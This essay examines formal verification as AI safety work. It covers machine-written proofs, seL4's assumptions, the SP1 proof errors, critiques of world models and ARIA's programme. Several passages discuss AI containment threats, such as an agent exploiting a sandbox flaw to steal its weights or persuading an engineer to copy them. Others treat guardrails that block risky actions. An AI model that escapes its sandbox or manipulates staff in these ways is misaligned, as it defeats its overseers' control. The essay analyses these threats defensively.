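### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, even easy specifications were of limited use because proofs took so long to write. AI systems have changed this quickly. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The proof is 13 million lines long, written in the proof assistant Lean, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

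The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* above 2. A program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. People who trust Lean and that one-line statement can accept the proof without reading the other 13 million lines.

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib checked it within a day and certified "both the statement and the proof". They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They had to certify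 the statement separately because a checker would also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

Mathematicians agreed long ago on what these theorems say, but software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong when people use it. He describes several start-ups that are trying to automate software verification, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex.

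Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* shows what a formal specification can involve. The company wanted to prove that any transaction its network accepts can still pay its fees when the network executes it. The rules make an exception for accounts that meet two conditions, one on their current status and one on their recent requests, and a correct specification has to include that exception. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company guesses that AI agents could now do more than 95% of it. The proof covers a model of the rules, so engineers still have to make sure that the running software matches the model.

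An experiment by Anthropic provides some evidence that finding the right specification is now the harder part. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects containing 21 known logic bugs (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, and that rule is often unwritten. The researchers ran each method with the source code alone, then again after adding the rule that each bug broke.

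| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing (trying many inputs) with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The striking improvement probably overstates how much a specification would help in practice. A program has to follow many rules, and the researchers supplied the one that was broken. Someone writing a specification in advance wouldn't have such a strong hint about where to look. The results without the rule may be inflated too, because Anthropic's recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024.

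AI systems can also help write specifications. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes AlphaProof Code, which a Google DeepMind team used to verify the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal. People set the scope, and AI agents helped draft the specifications. The agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled instructions follow the specification. They flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

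Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe, since someone who picks up an unlocked phone can read its messages whatever the library does. Letting agents choose the 1% for review is also a concern, because an agent that has misunderstood what the code is for may not realise that its specification needs checking. In its thesis, ARIA likewise expects that trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up. It wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that they can judge a specification without reading the proof.

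### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

An easy way to get a specification is to take it from existing tests. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, tried this on a large scale in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a response to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs.

A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. The test already defines which function to call, how to pass it the input and what counts as failure. Replacing "for every input we have tried" with "for every input" turns the test into a specification.

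Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests pass data into a library, across 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Programmers write assertions into code to stop the program if a condition, such as "this list is never empty", is false.

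The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful fraction of them. A proof can cover them all by induction. Suppose a decompression program writes to a block of memory one byte at a time and keeps a counter of the space left. The proof shows that the counter is correct at the start, and that if it is correct before the program writes a byte, it is correct afterwards, so it is correct after any number of bytes.

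If the program has a bug, the proof fails at some step. Suppose the program subtracts one from the counter without checking whether it is already zero. If the counter is 32 bits and can't hold negative numbers, it would jump from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The program would then behave as if it had four gigabytes of space left and write past the end of the block. A fuzzer finds this only if it generates a file that fills the block exactly, whereas someone attempting the proof has to deal with the case where the counter is zero.

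The project did find a bug of this general kind, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, which reports hundreds of hidden bugs in total. Some of them had gone unnoticed for years:

- A counter underflow could cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression.
- A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.
- A certain sequence of operations on file descriptors, the numbers that programs use to refer to open files, caused a read outside the permitted range.
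- A logic error made it possible to bypass a restriction on loading files.
- The popular XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.

Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, an openly published set of processor instructions. They give a stronger guarantee than proofs about source code, because a compiler can introduce errors when it translates the source. Rocq, an established proof checker formerly called Coq, confirmed every proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

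Anthropic stresses that the verified libraries are not free of bugs. The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. They cover only programs that are single-threaded (doing one thing at a time) and statically linked (containing all the library code they use), in a modelled Linux environment. Many real programs do several things at once, and bugs that depend on timing are among the hardest to find.

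The proof covers the compiled RISC-V code, while most phones and laptops use Arm or x86 processors, which run different instructions. The proof is good evidence that the source code is sound, but someone who runs the Arm version still has to trust the compiler or repeat the proof for that version.

The input limit may also be closer than it seems to the sizes that trigger real bugs. The image decoder failed at about 64 MB, which is roughly the limit of the guarantee. The proof would not cover a similar bug that needed a 70 MB photograph.

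The biggest limitation is that the proof covers only what the tests check. A decoder that turns every photograph into a black square has the no-crash property as long as it exits normally. Assertions can make the property much stronger. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it, and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof covers the library's output as well as the absence of crashes. It still doesn't cover properties that the test's author forgot to assert or functions that the test never calls.

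I still think this is the most useful demonstration so far of what machine-written proofs can do for ordinary software. It avoids the specification problem by choosing a property that nearly every program should have and relying on test authors for the rest. This approach doesn't work for harm or deception, because no existing library of tests defines them exactly.

### What seL4's proof assumes

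seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its first proof in 2009. They showed that everything its roughly 8,700 lines of C can do is allowed by an abstract specification of the kernel. Tom's Hardware says that seL4 took twenty years to prove, but the usual figure is about twenty person-years, including the development of tools.

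Later proofs added security properties. They show that if an administrator sets up the access rights correctly, one program can't change another's data without permission. A sandbox for an AI agent needs this kind of guarantee.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and that the kernel had started up properly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled code for some processors, so for those it no longer assumes a correct compiler. Other assumptions remain. For example, many devices can write to memory without going through the kernel, so an operator has to trust those devices or restrict them by other means.

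The security proofs also leave out timing. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program work out another's secrets from how long certain operations take. A proof that doesn't model timing can't rule out such attacks, even if every line of the kernel is correct. Tom's Hardware calls programs like seL4 practically bulletproof, which is a fair description of their code, but the computers that run them can still have these flaws.

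seL4's developers at least state these assumptions openly. A reader can find out what the proof covers and decide whether the rest is acceptable.

### The bug in SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube shows how hard that can be when the proofs are less mature. It is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. Other computers can check the certificate without rerunning the program. The Ethereum blockchain may come to depend on such machines, so an error could be very costly.

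In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had formally verified all 62 core instructions of its SP1 machine in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined what they had proved.

SP1 describes each step of a program as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. The row for addition has 34 numbers. The theorem for addition is roughly that if a row satisfies the equations and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then the state afterwards is the one that the official RISC-V specification requires. This is soundness for a single step, meaning that SP1 never accepts a wrong addition. The proofs assume that the steps fit together and that memory stays consistent between them.

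The bug was in how SP1 handled JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to another place in its code. A correct machine adds two numbers, then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero to get the address. SP1 left out the second step and required the sum itself to be divisible by four. If the sum is 1,001, a correct machine jumps to address 1,000, which is divisible by four. SP1 rejected 1,001, and in tests the program that produces its certificates crashed.

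The theorem about JALR was true, because it assumed that the uncorrected sum was divisible by four and so didn't cover a sum of 1,001. The bug made SP1 reject a correct step, which is a failure of completeness, a property the project had not tried to prove. It didn't violate soundness, because SP1 never accepted a wrong step. The practical effect is probably small, because compilers almost never produce such sums, though an attacker might use one to stop the system from working.

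An ordinary set of compliance tests found the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests for its version of RISC-V. The two it failed were for JALR and for an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. Succinct fixed JALR in its next release.

Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then used a language model to compare every theorem with the RISC-V specification, and found more problems. In the final count, only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

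| What was wrong with the proof | Instructions affected |
|---|---|
| It assumed away some valid inputs | 1 (JALR) |
| Its assumptions contradicted each other | 1 |
| It was unfinished and about the wrong operation | 4 |
| It was unfinished | 2 |
| There was no theorem | 3 |

The contradiction came from a copying error. The theorem for an instruction that compares two numbers assumed that the same number in the row was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof, although it established nothing about the machine. One could similarly prove that a battery both below 50 °C and above 60 °C never catches fire, because no such battery can exist. The instruction turned out to work correctly, and the proof was easy to repair.

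Four of the unfinished proofs were for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, but their specifications described loading one byte. Completing these proofs would have meant proving that SP1 executes the instructions incorrectly.

A proof checker can't detect a wrong specification, but some of these errors are easy to catch in other ways. Finding one case that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. Running the specification on examples with known answers would have exposed the one-byte loads. Gunton also recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of many small ones, because it is hard to work out what dozens of separate theorems prove together. Developers should also record which version of the software each proof covers, which the SP1 project had not done.

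SP1 was in some ways a favourable case because RISC-V has an official machine-readable specification, so nobody had to define what instructions such as addition should do. People still made mistakes in stating which part of the specification they were proving. A specification of harm would have no official version to check it against.

The same caution applies to verifiers. Anthropic looked for new bugs in addition to its benchmark of old ones, and Help Net Security reports that the company found some in the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler. The eBPF verifier is also software, so a bug in it may let an unsafe program into the kernel.

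### Is verified software an AI safety programme?

ARIA has shifted the initial focus of its applications work to cybersecurity. Ammann (2026), who directs the programme, argues that AI agents now write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it has not kept up. If AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, it is attractive to use proofs to remove whole classes of flaws.

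Formal verification is most clearly AI safety work when it is applied to the software that confines AI systems. An AI agent that can exploit a flaw in its sandbox isn't contained, whatever its access rules. Gekker and colleagues describe formally verifying security properties as a way to prevent specific dangerous AI actions, such as copying data out without authorisation.

RAND has studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the study. The answer probably differs from part to part. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for serving language models. Such software often handles several customers' queries on one graphics processor, and one concern behind the project is that a flaw could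 let one customer see another's data or bring the service down. Engineers know how to specify isolation between customers, which is a form of non-interference, but proving it would not stop an employee who is authorised to copy a model's weights from selling them.

ARIA argues in its call for such projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker confirms whatever the AI proves. This is right about proofs, but when AI systems also write the specifications, people have to trust either the AI or their own review of what it wrote.

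In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but denies that this is a substitute for work on AI safety. Some people propose building verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He thinks these tools would be uncompetitive, because explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers would keep using neural networks for those tasks, so the risks from neural networks would remain.

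His other objection is that a tool easily becomes an agent. Someone can ask it which action would be best, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat this in a loop. Each component might be verified never to crash or access memory it shouldn't. The robot could still do something terrible, because none of the verified properties concern what the robot is for.

The machine-written proofs of 2026 make verified software much cheaper to produce, which strengthens the part of the case that Hatfield-Dodds already accepted. They don't weaken these objections, because they don't supply a specification of harm and they cover conventional programs, not the weights of the large language models that helped write the proofs.

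Verified software is still useful. If an AI agent needs a flaw in the sandbox to steal its own weights, a proof that the sandbox has no such flaw rules out the theft, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The proof doesn't help if the agent can persuade an engineer to copy the weights for it, but a developer who has ruled out such flaws can concentrate on preventing that through work on the model's behaviour and the company's procedures.

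## When the model of the world is wrong

A proof about a battery relies on assumptions about how batteries heat up, and a proof about a chatbot would rely on assumptions about how people react to what they read. A proof checker can't confirm that these assumptions are true. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI think nobody will be able to build a world model accurate enough for a proof to provide much assurance against the threats people worry about most.

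### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson set out this case in detail in 2024, starting from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical things. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not cause the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars to fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the program. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths.

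Proving something about the world requires writing down the rules for how the world works. Dickson's next premise is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. In 2022 researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus affects someone would require simulating the whole body for years.

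Even complete rules would be useless without data on the starting conditions. A team at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on them, so he doesn't expect AI systems at the level of human experts to make a dramatic difference. Systems far beyond that level might, but the guarantees would come too late.

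He concludes that we can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods. His example is driverless cars. Lives are at stake and companies have invested heavily, yet no driverless car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

The premise about symbols is correct, but it shows only that guarantees about physical systems are conditional. These guarantees can still be valuable. For example, the battery proof turns a question about every possible charging plan into one about a few numbers, which engineers can measure.

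The premises about rules and data matter more because they concern whether such numbers exist for the serious threats. Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied that physics does have complete rules for everyday phenomena, namely the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Even if he is right, these theories are little help to an engineer. Engineers measure a battery's heating rate rather than calculate it from particle physics, and their measurements cover only the batteries and conditions they tested.

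Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but not with building models, and his prediction has held up fairly well so far. The huge machine-written proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and programs, whose rules people can state exactly.

### Accurate without being exact

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025, arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 °C, the prediction is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 30 °C or 49 °C. This largely answers the premise about starting data, because it is possible to calculate an upper limit for a battery's temperature without knowing the position of every atom in it.

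Ammann's example of a useful rough model is the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how large the error in this approximation could be. The robot's success shows that a rough model can be useful, which is easier than proving a limit on the model's errors.

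A model can also leave probabilities unspecified. Suppose 10% of days are hot, and the battery can overheat only on a hot day, with a chance of 0.1% if it is in good condition and 1% if it has aged. The engineers know how often hot days occur but have no idea whether the battery has aged.

One option is to guess that there is a 50% chance the battery has aged, which gives an overall risk of 0.055% a day. Imprecise probability avoids the guess by using a set of probability distributions instead of one, and reporting the lowest and highest risk they imply, here 0.01% and 0.1%. If the operator permits at most 0.06% a day, they would approve the battery based on the guess, even though its real risk may be 0.1%. Using the imprecise model, they would reject it until someone has checked its condition.

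In its 2026 thesis, ARIA calls these two kinds of uncertainty Bayesian, where people can assign probabilities, and Knightian, where they can't. It wants one modelling language that handles both. ARIA lists 22 theory projects it has funded towards this language, 15 of them still active. The projects are meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation.

However, considering a set of possibilities gives no protection against one outside it. The battery model already allowed for every heating rate up to 2 °C a minute, but if the true rate is 3 °C a minute, a monitor that lets the AI continue at 56 °C can let the battery reach 62 °C.

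Engineers can allow for a higher rate, but the AI then has less room to work:

| Assumed maximum heating per minute | AI may continue up to | Highest temperature if the true maximum is 3 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 56 °C | 62 °C |
| 3 °C | 54 °C | 60 °C |
| 5 °C | 50 °C | 56 °C |
| 10 °C | 40 °C | 46 °C |

A battery that normally sits at 40 °C could hardly charge at all under the last rule. To choose between the rows, engineers need evidence about batteries, which they can get by testing thousands of old ones. They can also fit a fuse that limits the charging power and therefore the heat from charging. But they could still overlook that a battery with an internal fault can release the energy it has already stored, which a fuse on the charger doesn't limit.

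Ammann's reply works reasonably well for the battery because the unknown quantity has a limit that people can measure and partly enforce. It is much less clear that the reply works when the unknown quantity is human behavior.

### Closed domains and human psychology

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

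In a written response to Ammann, he went further and called it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. He accepts that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, but objects that its supporters point to those domains to argue that it is feasible and to powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He also called the whole agenda vaporware, and said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose a bet he had made.

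Another participant in the discussion thought the label "vaporware" was unfair, because the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was less than a year old and its researchers had not promised major projects by then. That was a reasonable defence in early 2025, but it gets weaker with each year that passes without a demonstration.

Ammann agrees with some of this. She thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, as in electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also doubts that it suits problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out.

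An electricity grid shows how averaging helps. Suppose a million households each have a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, the number that do so will almost always be between 9,500 and 10,500. A grid operator can plan for that range without knowing the psychology of any particular household.

But the range is narrow only if households act independently. An AI system that can send a message to every household could persuade many of them to boil a kettle at once, and the number of kettles in use could then be far outside the range. A model based on how people normally behave may therefore stop being sound when an AI can influence them all.

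It is easy to write down a sound over-approximation of an individual reader by assuming that, after reading any message, the person might do anything they are physically able to do. But with this model a verifier would have to reject every message, including "good morning". To approve anything, it needs a stronger assumption, for instance that no message on some topic persuades more than 1% of readers to do something dangerous. Experiments with existing messages can't establish this for a system that may be more persuasive than any of the people who wrote them, and there is no equivalent of the fuse to enforce this limit.

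Some supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI would avoid the problem by not letting people read a dangerous system's unrestricted output. The system would deliver only answers that a verifier can check, such as plans for charging a battery. This restriction makes sense for battery charging, but it rules out conversation, advice and most kinds of writing. One critic asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work would be left.

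Software can be an open domain too. One commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to an online database and triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program never does this, the verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact. Proving that a program is safe from attack is often easier, because the model needs to describe only that program and the inputs it can receive.

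### DNA screening

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines shows how much the choice of model matters. Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds assumed that a machine would have to predict how any DNA sequence would affect the human body.

Omohundro later explained that he had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would have to prove that it never makes anything else. The proof would cover only the machine's software and hardware, including whether someone could tamper with them, so it would need no biology. The board would rely on biology to decide which sequences to approve, but nobody would prove those decisions correct. The machine would also refuse every sequence that the board hadn't considered, including most new research.

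Ammann's version uses a deliberately crude biological model. The verifier would check whether a sequence might enable one step that a virus needs to infect people, and reject the sequence if it can't rule this out. Predicting whether something could possibly infect people is far easier than predicting how ill they would become, so nobody has to simulate a body. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she would build around it is too hard for current technology.

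| | Approved list | Crude biological model |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | The machine | The machine and one step of infection |
| New sequences | All rejected | Approved if the model rules out infection |
| Main way the guarantee could fail | The board approves something harmful | The model is wrong about infection, or the harm doesn't involve infection |

Ammann's model covers more sequences, but its premise is harder to check. Dickson points out that a sequence can cause harm without being part of a virus, and a test for infection doesn't address that kind of harm. The approved list would be the better starting point for a machine that anyone can use, since the list's mistakes are mostly refusals of harmless requests. A research laboratory would probably find the list unusable.

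Both versions also need a way to show that the physical machine is the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular machine, but that works only if people can trust the hardware. ARIA still lists this as an open problem in its 2026 thesis.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can sometimes measure how wrong a sensor gets and build that error into the proof. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has developed this idea for vehicles that use neural networks to interpret camera images. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the approach to driving with a bad speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the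 limit.

A self-driving car typically has a perception system, which estimates things like the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a control system, which decides how to steer. Mitra's team first assumes that perception is perfect and shows that the control system is safe. They then find a band of perception error within which they can prove that the car stays safe. The requirement that perception error stay within this band is called a perception contract.

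Suppose a car has 0.9 metres of room on each side when centred in its lane, and the control system keeps the *estimated* distance from the centre below 0.5 metres. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the true distance stays below 0.8 metres and the car stays in its lane. If fog raises the error to 0.6 metres, the true distance could reach 1.1 metres and the car could leave its lane. The contract therefore has to state the conditions in which it holds, and the car needs a safe response when those conditions no longer hold.

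This proof doesn't require understanding how the neural network works. But someone still has to show that the network satisfies the contract, and Mitra describes that part of the guarantee as statistical. If the network makes ten estimates a second and 99.9% of them are within the band, 36 estimates an hour are outside it. If those errors are scattered, the car will probably correct each one a tenth of a second later. If they all occur during the same four seconds of glare, the car may leave the lane. The proof covers neither case, so the 99.9% figure doesn't tell us how often the car will be unsafe.

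Mitra's team has proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for autonomous aircraft. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for use in landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing's AI chief technologist, Dragos Margineantu, said the method improved a plane's alignment with the runway in simulations. Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year.

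These results show that Dickson's conclusion is a little too strong. People can prove useful things about a vehicle that relies on a neural network, provided they state and test the premise about the network's errors. But a perception contract only covers errors in what the vehicle perceives, so it doesn't help if the road is icier than the model assumes and the car responds differently to steering. Similarly, the battery's safety margin for a thermometer error of 0.5 °C doesn't protect against a heating rate of 3 °C a minute. Margineantu warns that most errors happen "when we do things that we think we know".

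### A Bayesian bound on harm

Another way to handle doubt about a model is to keep several models and use observations to choose between them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it and blocks the action if the risk may be too high.

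The guardrail begins with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well gain probability. Suppose there are three theories about how fast the battery heats up, and the AI wants to continue charging:

| Maximum heating per minute | Prior probability | Probability after some readings | Chance of overheating if the AI continues |
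|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 90% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 3 °C | 9% | 1.4% | 20% |
| 5 °C | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 0.37%. An operator who permits a 1% risk would let the AI continue. But if the theory of 5 °C a minute is true, the real risk is 90%.

The guardrail therefore looks for the most dangerous theory that is still plausible. In a simplified form, the bound is

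P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | τ), over every theory τ with P(τ | data) ≥ δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound ever fails. Nobody knows which theory is true, but the smallest prior on the list is 1%, so the operator can safely use that figure. With δ = 5%, the guardrail must consider every theory whose updated probability is at least 0.05%. The theory of 5 °C a minute is still above this cut-off, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action. If more readings reduce that theory's probability to 0.02%, the guardrail can drop it, and the bound falls to 20%.

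The bound works because the data are unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. The ratio of that theory's prior probability to its updated probability starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average. Like the gambler's money in the argument for reach-avoid supermartingales, the ratio therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, where the theory's probability is one-twentieth of its prior. If it doesn't reach 20, the true theory stays among those the guardrail considers, so the maximum is at least as high as the true risk.

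This argument doesn't require the observations to be independent, which matters because an AI's own actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues also study the case of independent observations, where the probability of the true theory eventually approaches 100%, as long as the other theories make different predictions. But the operator can't tell from this result how long that will take.

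The paper's experiment simulates a slot machine with several arms. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode, and the guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is too high. When the guardrail also accounts for less likely theories, it prevents more explosions, but the player earns less.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If a damaged battery heats by 8 °C a minute, none of the three theories is true, and the bound may be too low however much data the guardrail collects. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that this moves the problem again, from finding one correct model to finding a list that contains one. But that is progress, because including the truth among a thousand theories is much easier than picking it out in advance.

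A longer list of theories creates other difficulties. Each theory's prior probability gets smaller, so the cut-off falls and the guardrail has to account for more far-fetched dangers. It may then block almost everything until it has a lot of data. A longer list also requires more computation. In the slot machine example, a computer can calculate the probability of every theory exactly, but for a realistic world model it would have to approximate, and it might miss the one theory that predicts a disaster. Each theory must also include a definition of harm, and nobody has one for most of the harms people care about.

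### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to test whether world models could be good enough in practice. Under the 2024 thesis, AI systems would help experts build a model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. ARIA called this workflow a gatekeeper because a controller could be deployed only with a proof that it met the specification.

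The programme had three parts, each aimed at a common objection. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications, to answer people who say that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. The second, on machine learning, was meant to show that a controller with proven safety bounds could outperform one without them. The third, on applications, was meant to show that organisations would use such a controller. ARIA hoped for at least one convincing demonstration in a narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

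ARIA's larger ambition was political. It wanted to help create a global consensus that people should use the most powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. It thought countries and companies might agree if it could make superhuman AI agents safe within 15 years and if, until then, the restricted systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones.

In April 2025 the programme was still following this plan. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams would work on applications. ARIA also invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to run the entire machine-learning part of the programme.

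ARIA never awarded the grant. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the process immediately.

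ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The 2026 thesis cites the pace of AI progress as one reason for the new direction. The other is that ARIA now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so it wants to make society more resilient instead.

According to the programme's website, the physical applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA says this relied on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which events have since falsified. A gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one if anyone can get a powerful model without it.

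None of these reasons is that world models turned out to be too inaccurate. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before it could test whether they were, so Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have not been proved right. But the programme has moved towards problems where their objections are weakest, because a processor follows published rules and a proof about a firewall doesn't need a theory of how people behave.

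Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, which are increasingly connected over the internet. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, cites an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers couldn't break into it. As in the Mars example, the proof covered only the software and didn't establish that the helicopter wouldn't crash.

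ARIA has now given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says teams under its cybersecurity call work in eight-week cycles, and that a separate team attacks each verified system. These attacks are a sensible precaution because attackers can try things that the proof's assumptions leave out. Ammann herself warns that getting the specification and the assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

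The physical projects have produced less so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of them and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test these. But ARIA has not reported an AI system that controls a grid, a supply chain or another physical system with a proven bound on the risk. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

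## What a proof is worth when its assumptions are uncertain

Suppose a verifier proves that a battery has at most a one in a billion chance of overheating this year, provided it heats by at most 2 °C a minute. The engineers are 99% sure that the heating rate stays within that limit. The real chance of overheating could then be as high as about 1%, ten million times the proven bound.

### Adding the doubt to the bound

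The battery can overheat either when the assumptions hold or when they fail, so

P(harm) = P(assumptions hold) × P(harm if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(harm if they fail)

The first product is at most the proven bound, *b*, because no probability exceeds 1. For the same reason, the second is at most *d*, the probability that the assumptions fail. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ *b* + *d*

A stronger proof would hardly help the battery's operator. Lowering *b* from one in a billion to one in a trillion still leaves a total of about 1%.

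The engineers can get a tighter bound if they know how likely harm is when the assumptions fail. If that chance is at most *h*, the total chance of harm is at most *b* + *h* × *d*. For example, a battery that heats slightly too fast may overheat only in unusually hot weather. If *h* is 10%, the bound falls to about 0.1%. The engineers need separate evidence for this 10%, because the proof applies only when the assumptions hold.

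| Proven bound | Doubt about the assumptions | Chance of harm if they fail | Total risk, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Unknown | 1% |
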